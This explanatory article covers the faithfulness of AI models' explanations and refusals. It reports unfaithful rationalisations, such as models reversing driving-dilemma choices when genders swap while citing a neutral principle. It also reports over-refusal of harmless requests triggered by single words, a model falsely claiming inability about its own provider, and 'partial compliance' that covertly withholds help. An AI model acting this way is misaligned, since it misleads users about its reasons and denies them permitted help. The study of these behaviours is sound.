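Suppose an observer gets 70 of 100 predictions right without explanations and 79 right with them. The gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. An observer who improves from 90 to 93 has the same gain. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative number means they made predictions worse.

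One motive for the new measure was that hint experiments had stopped working on the leading models. In a summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues write that these models now rarely follow the hints, and that Anthropic stopped using its version of the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the document it published with that model, Anthropic conceded that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

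The researchers tested 18 models from five families: Alibaba's Qwen 3, Google's Gemma 3 and Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the model had to predict something about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The two cases in each pair differed in at most two features, and the researchers drew both from existing records to avoid describing impossible people. The seventh dataset contained dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one group or another. Five AI models, none of them the most capable available, served as observers.

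Every model's explanations improved the observers' predictions on average. The gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table covers five of the 18 models and includes how often all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

| Model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
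| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The gain increased with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. It also varied greatly by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on the driving dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions on the driving dilemmas much worse, with a gain of −30.4%.

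With the Qwen models, the researchers also compared the explanations written for users with the chains of thought. The explanations helped the observers more, although they averaged 135 words and the chains of thought averaged 722. The observers may have struggled to find the relevant parts of the longer text, so the gain may depend on intelligibility as well as faithfulness. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) supports this reading. In its tests, explanations that pointed to influential sentences in a text improved predictions much more than those that pointed to single words or word fragments.

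### Whether the model knows more than an outsider

An explanation can improve an observer's predictions without drawing on any knowledge of the model that made the decision. For example, a sensible discussion of heart disease might help no matter who wrote it. To check for this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The observers did slightly worse with the replacements. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, the largest drop among the five families. The smallest was 1.7 percentage points, for Gemma 3.

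One pair of cases shows how a model's own explanation can help observers predict its answers better than another model's explanation can. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time there, while Claude stressed that her salary and position were low for her age and education. In the second case, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer to the second case correctly when they read that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when they read the other model's.

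The researchers take the overall difference as evidence that models have self-knowledge that an outsider cannot work out from their answers. The difference appeared in every family, even when the outside model was stronger, but it is small. Most of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation, so most of it did not depend on self-knowledge. Explanations also reduced the observers' tendency to predict a new decision whenever the case changed. In cases where the decision stayed the same, one observer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without explanations and 18.2% with them.

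### Explanations that misled every observer

Explanations that help on average can still mislead in some cases. For about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction. Some observers might have been wrong without the explanation too, so the explanations did not necessarily cause all of these errors.

In one of the driving dilemmas, a car with failed brakes could hit a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. The two groups had the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It explained that keeping to the current path "is generally preferred over swerving", and that a car should not deliberately hit pedestrians when it has an alternative. When the researchers put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. Under the principle it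 had stated, the car should hit the barrier in both versions, and its explanation never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and also cited a principle against actively causing harm.

The researchers recorded only one answer to each version, so a single reversal could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when models from two companies reverse in the same direction.

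In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000. It called her occupation the dominant factor and did not mention her race or marital status. But it predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education earned $50,000 or less. Since race and marital status both changed, this pair cannot show which of them mattered. Matton avoids this problem by changing one thing at a time.

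Across all the income cases, changes to education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes to race, sex or age did not. The researchers conclude that most of the unfaithfulness they found reflects difficulty in describing how the model weighs relevant factors, not an attempt to hide bias. That conclusion concerns how often explanations misled the observers, and it does not rule out small effects that the explanations don't mention, such as that of religion on loan decisions in *Biases in the Blind Spot*.

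### How reliable the tests are

All of these tests assume that if a decision changes, the researchers' edit caused the change. Herrewijnen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. A model's answers vary between runs, and they may also change in response to edits that a person would consider trivial, such as removing a comma. Asking the model for an explanation can also affect its answer.

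*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated how much random variation in the models' answers affected its results. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the gain for an imaginary observer who always knew each model's most common answer. This gain was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with measured gains of about 35% for both. Random variation therefore limits what any explanation could achieve, but it accounts for less than half of the shortfall. The wording of the instructions had little effect on the average gain, which stayed between 26% and 30% when the researchers told Qwen 3 32B to act as a general assistant, a professional or a specialist.

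Artificial inputs are a more serious problem for tests that delete or redact words. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models may still classify a review as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling. The explanation may have cited the wrong words, or the model may have used those words the first time and guessed when they were missing. Models may also refuse to answer when the text looks unnatural, and text written by another AI model may contain patterns that affect the result.

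Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested seven measures in a setting where they knew which explanation was right. They made two altered versions of a model, usually by supplying false facts in its prompt. In their example, one version treats Berlin as the capital of France and the other treats London as such. Both should deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. A good measure should score the Berlin explanation above the London one for the Berlin version. Choosing at random would succeed half the time, and none of the measures beat that across all four tasks and both models.

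The measures with only two or three possible scores did worst. An older form of simulatability picked the right explanation at most 7.7% of the time, because it usually scored both explanations the same, which counted as a failure. Its observers predict the answer to the original question, and either explanation would lead them to "no". The newer version uses a related question, which might separate the two. If someone asked whether London was the capital of France, only the London explanation would lead an observer to expect a "yes". Zaman and Srivastava did not test this version. Their own method is also imperfect, because in one task the model often did not adopt the false facts.

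AI observers may also make little use of the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had AI models predict the labels that small classifiers gave to texts, such as a profession for a biography. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test cases, so an observer that always chose the correct label would score 50%. Observers given only the label names, with no explanations or examples, scored above 70% on several datasets because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers. Explanations added little to these scores. When the researchers hid the label names, the best-scoring explanations were ones that simply revealed them.

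The gain formula offers some protection, because an observer that ignores the explanation makes the same predictions with and without it and so shows no gain. But this also means that a faithful explanation looks useless if the observer ignores it. Poché and colleagues used models with at most 15 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) as observers, and larger models may make better use of the explanations.

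### AI observers and human readers

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used only AI models as observers, so it does not show how much of the 11% to 37% gain a lay reader would get, or whether people would see through the explanations that misled all five AI models. For example, an AI observer can apply a remark about a grade 3 tumour to a new patient, but a lay reader may not know whether grade 3 is better or worse than grade 1.

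*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer (presented as a "robot's"), and a follow-up question. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 5% by the formula above. With 700 follow-up questions, an improvement that small could be due to chance. The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

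The questions and models differ from those in the larger study, so the two gains are not directly comparable. But Hong and Roth also used AI observers, and across a wider set of explanations the stronger one improved by about 15 percentage points and the weaker by about 31. On the questions that volunteers had answered, the AI observer's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Random yes-or-no guesses would match about half the time, so this result gives little support for using AI observers as stand-ins for lay readers.

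The volunteers' comments suggest why explanations helped in some cases and not in others. Volunteers predicted the model's answers well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. One explanation mentioned the programme that gives eligible American pupils free or cheaper lunches, and a volunteer used this to work out how the model would answer whether few students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the next answer. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation turning a correct prediction into a wrong one.

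## Explaining a refusal

When an AI assistant refuses a request, the user is in much the same position as a rejected loan applicant. The model may give a reason, but the user usually can't tell whether it is what caused the refusal. Refusals can be even harder to explain than loan decisions, because the model doesn't always make the decision. A separate program may have blocked the request, or the company that runs the service may have told the model to avoid the subject. What the model can truthfully tell the user depends on what stopped the request and whether the model has any information about it.

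### What can cause a refusal

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a trained model can refuse without consulting any rule. If it doesn't write a chain of thought, it has to decide before its first word, because a response that begins "Sorry, I can't" is already a refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) makes this point and cites earlier research which found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response. Any reason the model then gives is post-hoc. The model could truthfully tell the user that it declined and that developers train models to decline requests like this one. It could also guess which part of the request mattered, as long as it said it was guessing.

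A safety filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with harmful requests, and in 2% of cases the only response was an error showing that a filter had blocked the request. If a filter stops a request before it reaches the model, the model has no decision of its own to explain, and it has no record of the filter's decision unless the company supplies one. When the user asks what happened, the model may make up a reason. It can instead truthfully answer that it doesn't know and that something outside it may have blocked the message. Only the company that runs the filter can explain more.

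A company that builds a service on another company's model can give the model instructions that users never see. OpenAI (2025) ranks these instructions above the user's in its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. Suppose a retailer tells its chatbot not to discuss refunds. The model receives this instruction as text, so it should be able to explain the refusal accurately, but the retailer may also have told it to keep the instruction confidential. In that case, the model could still truthfully tell the user that the service restricts the topic. OpenAI can also add instructions that the retailer may not know about, so the retailer may not be able to fully explain a refusal either.

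Sometimes a model can't do what the user wants because it lacks a tool, a document or recent information. It can often check this and tell the user exactly what is missing. OpenAI's models, for example, receive a list of the tools they can use. But a model may also say it can't do something that it can do. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes an 86-turn conversation in which a model readily assessed outside companies, institutions and even fictional organisations. When asked about its own provider, it repeatedly replied that the function was not available or that it could not judge without internal documents. One conversation can't show how common this is, and Lee makes no claim about the cause. Users can test a claimed inability more easily than most other stated reasons for refusing, by asking for the same kind of task on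 a different subject.

Some models reason about a written policy before they respond. OpenAI trained its open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B using deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall its developer's safety policies and apply them in its chain of thought. When Yamaguchi and colleagues asked it how to equip a fentanyl laboratory, it wrote that the request was disallowed and named a policy on "Illicit behavior". After writing this, a model can truthfully report which policy it considered and how it applied it. But it learned the policy in training and can't look it up, so it may get the wording wrong. It might also have refused even if the policy had been different.

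### When a reasoning model decides

A policy that a model cites in its reasoning can only have influenced the refusal if the model had not already decided to refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested when four open models decide, using 1,946 requests that ranged from borderline to clearly harmful. Each model wrote five separate chains of thought per request, then five responses from each chain. An automatic grader scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, specific help. If a model decides before it starts reasoning, the scores should not depend on which chain a response came from. Something in the chains must have made the difference when every response from one chain refuses and every response from another complies.

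All four models produced this pattern on some requests. Once a chain of thought was complete, the outcome usually varied little. GPT-OSS-20B's scores for responses from the same chain had an average standard deviation of 0.003. Other requests led to a refusal every time, and this experiment can't show whether the models decided to refuse them before or during their reasoning.

The researchers then looked for where in the chain the outcome became fixed. They chose requests where the chain clearly mattered, kept only its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each cutoff. GPT-OSS-20B's decision formed gradually over the chain. But the decision of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1, was often fixed by the end of the first sentence.

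Small differences in that sentence could reverse the outcome. One request asked the small model to teach someone how to commit identity theft. When the model's reasoning began by saying it was trying to figure out how someone might do this, it almost always complied, with an average score of 0.98. When the reasoning began by saying someone was asking it how to do this, it refused all 15 times. A second small model, also trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, responded to the two openings in much the same way.

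If the small model refuses and explains that identity theft harms people, the explanation is true, but it is equally true when the model complies with the same request. The difference comes from a phrase the model happened to write, and the user can't tell this from the response. GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought may be more informative, because when a decision forms over many sentences, the text is more likely to include the reasons for it. Both findings apply to requests that were selected because a model sometimes refuses them and sometimes answers them.

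### Harmless requests that contain the wrong word

The wording of a request can matter as much as the wording of the model's reasoning, which is a particular problem for people who ask for something harmless. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) collected harmless requests that eight open models refused. They replaced one word in each request with a synonym not associated with harm, and the refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word they did not expect to matter changed the rate by at most 2 points.

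They also made one model, Qwen3.5-4B, refuse harmless requests by adding an unrelated word to the end of each. They used 20 requests that the model normally refused less than 1% of the time, and chose words to which it reacted strongly. These tended to be sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crimes. The model refused 37 percentage points more often with these words than with neutral ones. In 98.6% of these refusals, it treated the added word as part of the request.

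An explanation of a refusal can misdescribe both the decision and the request. Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen program on a laptop, and the word "kill" triggers a refusal. If the model says it can't help with violence, it gives an ethical reason for a decision triggered by a single word, and it wrongly implies that the user wanted to hurt someone. A faithful explanation would name the word, which would also be more useful because the user could try again with "close".

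Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found that models are poor at judging which edits would change their own decisions, so a model may be unable to name the word that triggered its refusal. Zhang and colleagues used measurements of the model's internal states to find the word. Developers can do this with their own models, but ordinary users can't. Users can reword the request and see whether the model answers, but they have little reason to try if the model has told them that the request is wrong.

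### The reasons models give

In an August 2026 study, Li and colleagues counted the reasons that models state when they refuse. They gave 200 harmful requests from 14 categories to each of 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, and collected 3,200 responses. The models complied fully or partly in 21% of cases and wrote a response that did not comply in 77%. GPT-5.5 then sorted the refusals by the reason stated. Its classification matched the human one in 72 of the 77 refusals that the researchers used to check it.

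| Reason stated | Share of refusals | When the reason would be faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics: the request is harmful, improper or illegal | 70% | The harm or wrongdoing led the model to refuse |
| None | 23% | There is no reason to check |
| Policy: the model's rules do not allow it | 6% | A rule led the model to refuse |
| Capacity: the model is unable to do it | 1% | The model lacks the means to do it |

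These figures describe only the reasons that the models stated. Li and colleagues did not test whether those reasons caused the refusals.

Ethical reasons probably justified most of these refusals, because the requests were harmful. They may also have caused the refusals indirectly, if a developer trained the model to refuse such requests because of the harm they could do. But an ethical reason neither justified nor indirectly caused the refusal given to the person with the frozen laptop. The study included only harmful requests, so it can't show how often models give ethical reasons for refusing harmless ones.

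The low share of policy reasons is notable because companies decide what to train their models to refuse. As Li and colleagues point out, a policy reason places responsibility on the company's rules, while an ethical reason places it on the user's request. Users who read that their request is unethical may not realise that a company chose what to refuse or that another company might choose differently. They may also not think to complain to the company if the refusal seems wrong.

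Models differed greatly in how they explained refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Two Llama 3.1 models also usually gave none. When Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning first, refusals without a reason fell from 18% to 9% of its total and those with an ethical reason rose from 75% to 83%, but other models did not change in the same way. A model that gives more reasons is not necessarily more faithful, and although users learned very little from GPT-4o's unexplained refusals, they could not be misled about the cause.

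Giving ethical reasons for a refusal can also upset the reader. About 40% of refusals in the suicide and self-harm category described the request or the intention behind it as wrong. Li and colleagues contrast this with clinical guidance, which calls for a non-judgemental attitude, and warn that such judgements could deepen the distress of people who already feel ashamed.

### The refusals people prefer

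Wester and colleagues compared several styles of refusal in 2024. According to Li and colleagues, people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than responses that gave information or suggested something else.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, built on that work with 480 participants in the United States, who made 3,840 evaluations. Participants read a neutral request together with a motive to imagine. For example, they might ask for classic jokes in order to compile a light-hearted book, or in order to rework them into something offensive. They then rated a response on seven-point scales. It either complied fully or took one of four forms that the researchers counted as refusals:

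- a direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection, which declined and offered related information
- "partial compliance", which gave general information but left out the specifics

Participants preferred full compliance, even when imagining a malicious motive. Among the refusals, they liked direct ones least and partial compliance most. Partial compliance lowered their positive ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explanations and redirections fell in between, with explanations rated slightly higher, especially on transparency.

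Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a response that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and never mentions refusing. They write that it creates an "illusion of compliance". Participants preferred it to the other types of refusal and even rated it as more transparent than a direct refusal, although a user who reads "I can't answer that" at least knows that the model has not answered. A user who gets a vague answer may conclude that there is nothing more to know, and so never rephrase the request or look elsewhere.

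Participants may have preferred partial compliance because it gave them information on the subject they had asked about, rather than because it concealed what was left out. The study did not include a response that gave the same information and openly stated that something was missing, so it can't separate the appeal of the information from the appeal of the concealment.

The study also can't show whether people prefer true reasons to false ones. GPT-4o wrote every response on instruction, including the refusals with explanations, so the reasons it gave did not explain any real decision. The higher ratings for these refusals suggest that people like being given a reason, but not that they can recognise a faithful one.

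Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance because it keeps users engaged without giving them details they could act on. They found that nine language models rarely used it, and that the reward models used in training often ranked it last among the refusals. If developers trained models to match users' preferences, refusals would become more pleasant but harder for users to recognize.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

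On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists "honesty and transparency" and "faithfulness to human intent" among them. The latter means doing what people want and is unrelated to faithful explanation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value of honesty requires the model not to mislead people about its knowledge, its actions or its doubts. Applied to refusals, this would require a model to make clear that it is refusing and to admit when it doesn't know why.

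Many of the changes to OpenAI's Model Spec since the 2025 edition have little to do with refusals. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI removed most of its style rules and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz found the "red-line" principles unchanged and no fundamental change to the order in which instructions take priority.

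In the 2025 edition, those principles include a commitment that people should be able to learn the important rules and reasons behind the models' behaviour. OpenAI meets this commitment mainly by publishing the Spec. Users can look up the general rules there, but they can't find out which rule, if any, led to a particular refusal, or that the word "kill" set it off. The commitment covers only OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages but does not require other companies that use its models to follow it, so the retailer's customers may get no explanation.

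The 2025 edition also requires a model that can't carry out an instruction to say so, with exceptions for confidential information. OpenAI says it hides some chains of thought for competitive reasons and because they may contain material that conflicts with its policies, such as reasoning about forbidden answers.

The 2026 edition adds guidance on using saved memories and earlier conversations, which might make some refusals harder to explain. By Mowshowitz's account, the model should work this material in silently or naturally where possible. That may be welcome when an assistant remembers that someone is a vegetarian. But if a remark from an old conversation contributes to a refusal and the model doesn't mention it, the explanation leaves out part of the cause.

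Models don't always behave as the Spec describes. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the new edition, and the 2025 edition contains the same admission. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Spec.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's reliance on rules, but its guidance on refusals is quite specific. Claude should be open about declining and should not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best effort, which rules out the kind of partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues tested. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons. Companies that build services on Claude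 can restrict what it discusses, but it should still tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid even white lies, and wants the reasoning it writes before an answer to reflect what actually drives its behaviour.

### Withholding a reason and giving a false one

Under Anthropic's constitution, a model may withhold its reason for refusing but may not give a false one. OpenAI similarly asks for truthfulness, with exceptions for confidential information. Security, confidentiality or brevity can justify withholding a reason, but these justifications differ in strength and in how much they allow a model to withhold.

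The security argument is that an accurate reason can help someone get around a refusal. If a single word can trigger a refusal, naming it tells a malicious user what to change. The same information would help the person with the frozen laptop, and the model may not be able to tell the two users apart. The argument is much weaker when the reason is general. Citing a published policy on weapons, for example, gives an attacker almost no new information.

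Confidentiality can protect users as well as companies. A bank, for example, has good reason to hide the instructions its chatbot uses to spot fraud, since its customers would suffer if fraudsters learned them. Users have less reason to accept silence that only shields a company from its competitors. Even when the content of an instruction must stay secret, the model can usually tell users that the service has restricted the subject.

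It makes sense to keep a refusal short at first, because many users probably care more about what they can get instead than about the reason. Li and colleagues found that 55% of refusals offered another topic or kind of help, while 39% supplied some other useful content. Users who want a reason can ask for it afterwards, and brevity doesn't justify withholding it then.

When training or a filter causes a refusal, the model has little information about why it refused. Giving no reason is then better than making one up, but the user can't tell whether the model is unable to identify the reason or is withholding it. Saying that the model can't identify the reason would be more informative and would create little security risk.

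When a model refuses without explaining why, users may not know what to do next, because that depends on the cause. They should reword the request if one word triggered the refusal, report the problem if a filter made a mistake, call the retailer if it has restricted the subject, and find another program if the model lacks a tool. "I can't help with that" could apply to any of these cases. The word "can't" may also suggest that the model is unable to do the task, although inability was the stated reason in only 1% of the refusals that Li and colleagues studied. A model could often name the kind of cause without revealing the details, which would give users much of what they need to decide.

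The ban on false reasons is harder to apply to models than to people. A person who gives a false reason often knows the true one, but a model may have no information about it. If the ban covers only deliberate lies, it allows most rationalisations. To protect users, it would also have to cover reasons that the model has no evidence for. A model could still write that a request is dangerous and defend that judgement, but it could write "I refused because it is dangerous" only if it had grounds for believing that the danger led to the refusal.

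A user who asks "Why did you refuse?" and reads "That would be dangerous" is likely to take the danger to be the cause, even if the model gave it only as a justification. To avoid misleading the user, the model would have to add that it can't identify what triggered the refusal. Zheng and colleagues did not test a refusal with this admission, so their results don't show whether users would welcome its honesty or find it as frustrating as getting no reason.

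## Simplifying an explanation, and having a second model write it

A retailer's chatbot that tells a customer "this service restricts that topic" gives a true explanation of the refusal but leaves out almost all the detail. Explanations of loans, diagnoses and recommendations also have to leave things out, because few people would read the full account. How much accuracy is lost depends on what is omitted. A company can also have a second model shorten or reword the explanation, but that model did not make the decision and can add its own mistakes.

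### The trade-off as a formula

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, expressed the trade-off between faithfulness and simplicity as a formula. Their method, called LIME, explains one decision at a time. It makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text, and records what the original model does with each. It then looks for a much simpler model that gives similar results, counting the copies closest to the original case most heavily. That simple model serves as the explanation. LIME chooses the g that minimises

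L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where x is the case, f is the original model and g is a candidate explanation. L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. πₓ sets how much each altered copy counts, depending on how close it is to x. To calculate L, Ribeiro and colleagues square the difference between the two models' results for each copy, multiply it by the copy's weight, and add up the results:

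L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, and z′ is a simplified description of it, such as a list of the words it still contains. For text, "Why Should I Trust You?" sets Ω to zero for explanations of up to K words and to infinity for longer ones, so LIME looks for the closest match within K words. The paper keeps K constant but suggests that it could be as large as the user can handle.

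An invented example shows a possible downside of such a limit. Two lenders score applications out of 100 and approve those that reach 65. An applicant with six problems applies to both, and each lender's model deducts points for them.

| Problem | Lender A deducts | Lender B deducts |
|---|---|---|
| High existing debt | 30 | 12 |
| A missed payment | 20 | 12 |
| Short time in current job | 4 | 10 |
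| Short credit history | 4 | 10 |
| No savings | 2 | 10 |
| Recent change of address | 2 | 10 |
| **Final score** | **38** | **36** |

An explanation that lists all six deductions matches either model exactly, so L is zero. If an explanation can cite only two factors, the best one for both lenders cites the debt and the missed payment and assumes an average deduction for everything else. If all 64 possible combinations of the six problems count equally, the average squared mismatch is 10 for lender A and 100 for lender B, so the explanation is typically off by about 3 points for A and 10 for B.

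Both short explanations correctly predict a refusal for this applicant. If the applicant pays off the debt, lender A's short explanation predicts a score of 74. The real score is 68, and the lender approves the loan. Lender B's short explanation predicts 68, but the real score is 48, and the lender refuses again. Even if the applicant could also undo the missed payment, lender B's score would rise only to 60. Cutting the explanation from six factors to two therefore misled lender B's applicant but did lender A's no practical harm.

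Dropping a factor doesn't raise the mismatch if the factor has no effect near the case, or if it always changes together with one that remains. If everyone with a short credit history had also just started a new job, an explanation could leave out the credit history, assign its 10 points to the job, and still predict every score correctly. LIME makes this misattribution less likely by removing factors at random, but an explanation that predicts well, and so has a low L, can still name the wrong causes.

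Some decisions have no good short explanation of this kind. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME explains image decisions by highlighting patches of the picture, and highlighting patches can't show that the colour of the whole picture mattered. A model's behaviour may also change too abruptly near the case being explained for any simple weighted sum to match it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the explanation matches the model and showing users the estimate, which would at least warn them when the match is poor.

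### What people want from a short explanation

The limit K restricts an explanation's length without specifying what a reader would want it to contain. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller's survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, concludes that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. They pick one or two, and their biases influence which. They also find statistical generalisations unsatisfying without a causal explanation. For example, many people told "Most applicants like you default" would still wonder why.

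Explanations are also contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another they had in mind. A short answer can therefore be complete. As Miller and colleagues note in *Explainable AI* (2017), someone answering a contrastive question needs to know only what differs between the two cases, not every cause of the outcome. For example, Gemma rejected the casually worded loan application but approved the formal version. If the applicant asks why the decisions differed, the wording is a complete answer.

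But people seldom say which alternative they have in mind, so whoever writes the explanation can choose it. A lender could compare the rejected applicant with someone who wanted the money for home repairs and mention only the vacation. The explanation might be true for that comparison and still hide the effect of the wording.

When language models choose what to include in an explanation, they don't always choose as people do. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked small open models which words in a film review supported their judgment that it was positive or negative. Without precise instructions, the models returned about 80% of the words, whereas people had marked about 30%. When the researchers limited the number of words, most of the models' choices in English agreed moderately well with people's. A technical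 attribution method picked words that had little in common with the models' choices or people's.

To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle hid the chosen words and measured how much less likely the model became to give the same answer. The words chosen by people, the models and the attribution method did about equally well. If very different selections can be similarly faithful by this measure, faithfulness alone can't determine which short explanation a reader should get.

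### When a simplification becomes a misrepresentation

Some philosophers argue that a partly false explanation can still give real understanding. In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin points out that scientists knowingly use models that are not true and don't expect to replace them with true ones. She considers such falsehoods central to scientific understanding, not just convenient. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas particles as if they never interacted, yet it explains well how the pressure, volume and temperature of many gases are related. Other philosophers reply that the false parts are merely convenient and that all the understanding comes from the true parts.

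*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) uses the comparison with science to defend LIME. Critics call LIME's explanations rationalisations because its simple model works quite differently from the original and sometimes gives different results. Fleisher answers that the same is true of many scientific models, and that people can still learn from an approximation. This is a reasonable defence of LIME, which fits its simple model to what the original model does. It doesn't extend to a reason that a language model makes up, because nothing ties that reason to the decision.

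Michael Strevens, another philosopher, offers a rule for telling good simplifications from bad ones. As Sullivan (2024) describes it in *SIDEs*, an explanation should keep the factors that make a difference to the outcome and distort only those that don't. The gas law, which ignores interactions between particles, fits this rule at low pressure and high temperature, where those interactions hardly matter. At high pressure they do matter, so physicists need a different law.

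Sullivan contrasts this with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the national health institute assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The shortcut put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later dropped it. Sullivan finds that leading ways of explaining AI decisions, including feature attribution, often break Strevens's rule too.

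One way to apply the rule for a lay user is to ask whether someone who reads the shorter explanation would still predict the decision correctly in the cases that matter to them. If the applicant wants to know whether paying off the debt would help, lender A's two-factor explanation passes this test and lender B's fails. The explanation given to the family refused public housing also fails, because it mentioned the family's assets but not the home they owned.

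This test can also require an explanation to mention small influences that LIME would drop. Religion had such a small effect on Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals that leaving it out of the explanation would barely increase the average mismatch. But an applicant who suspects religious discrimination wants to know what would happen to an identical application from someone of another faith. An explanation that omits religion will mislead that applicant in the cases where religion changes the decision.

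The test is harder to use when nobody knows which cases matter to the reader. Few applicants would think to ask about their tone, so an explanation tailored to their likely questions would leave it out. Passing the test also doesn't justify giving a false reason. An explanation that attributes the effect of an applicant's credit history to their job may predict decisions perfectly, but an applicant who wants to check the lender's records needs to know that their credit history counted.

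### Turning scores into prose

Many lenders use statistical models that calculate risk from a table of data, rather than language models. A common way to explain these models' decisions is SHAP, a feature attribution method that averages a factor's effect on the result over all possible combinations of factors. Few applicants could interpret a SHAP score of +0.135, so a company can have a language model write a letter based on the scores.

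In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested this process on loan refusals and on invented decisions about promotions, remedial classes and law school admission. They gave five language models 100 cases from each of four datasets. Each prompt contained the person's details, typical values for people who had received the better outcome, the calculated risk, and the three factors with the largest SHAP scores. One resulting letter told a loan applicant that the biggest problem was the 48-month repayment period, compared with an average of around 18 months among approved applicants. It added that the applicant's credit history had counted in their favour.

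The researchers checked each letter for errors in the three factors' values, in whether each factor had helped or hurt, and in their order of importance.

| Model | Correct value | Correct direction | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
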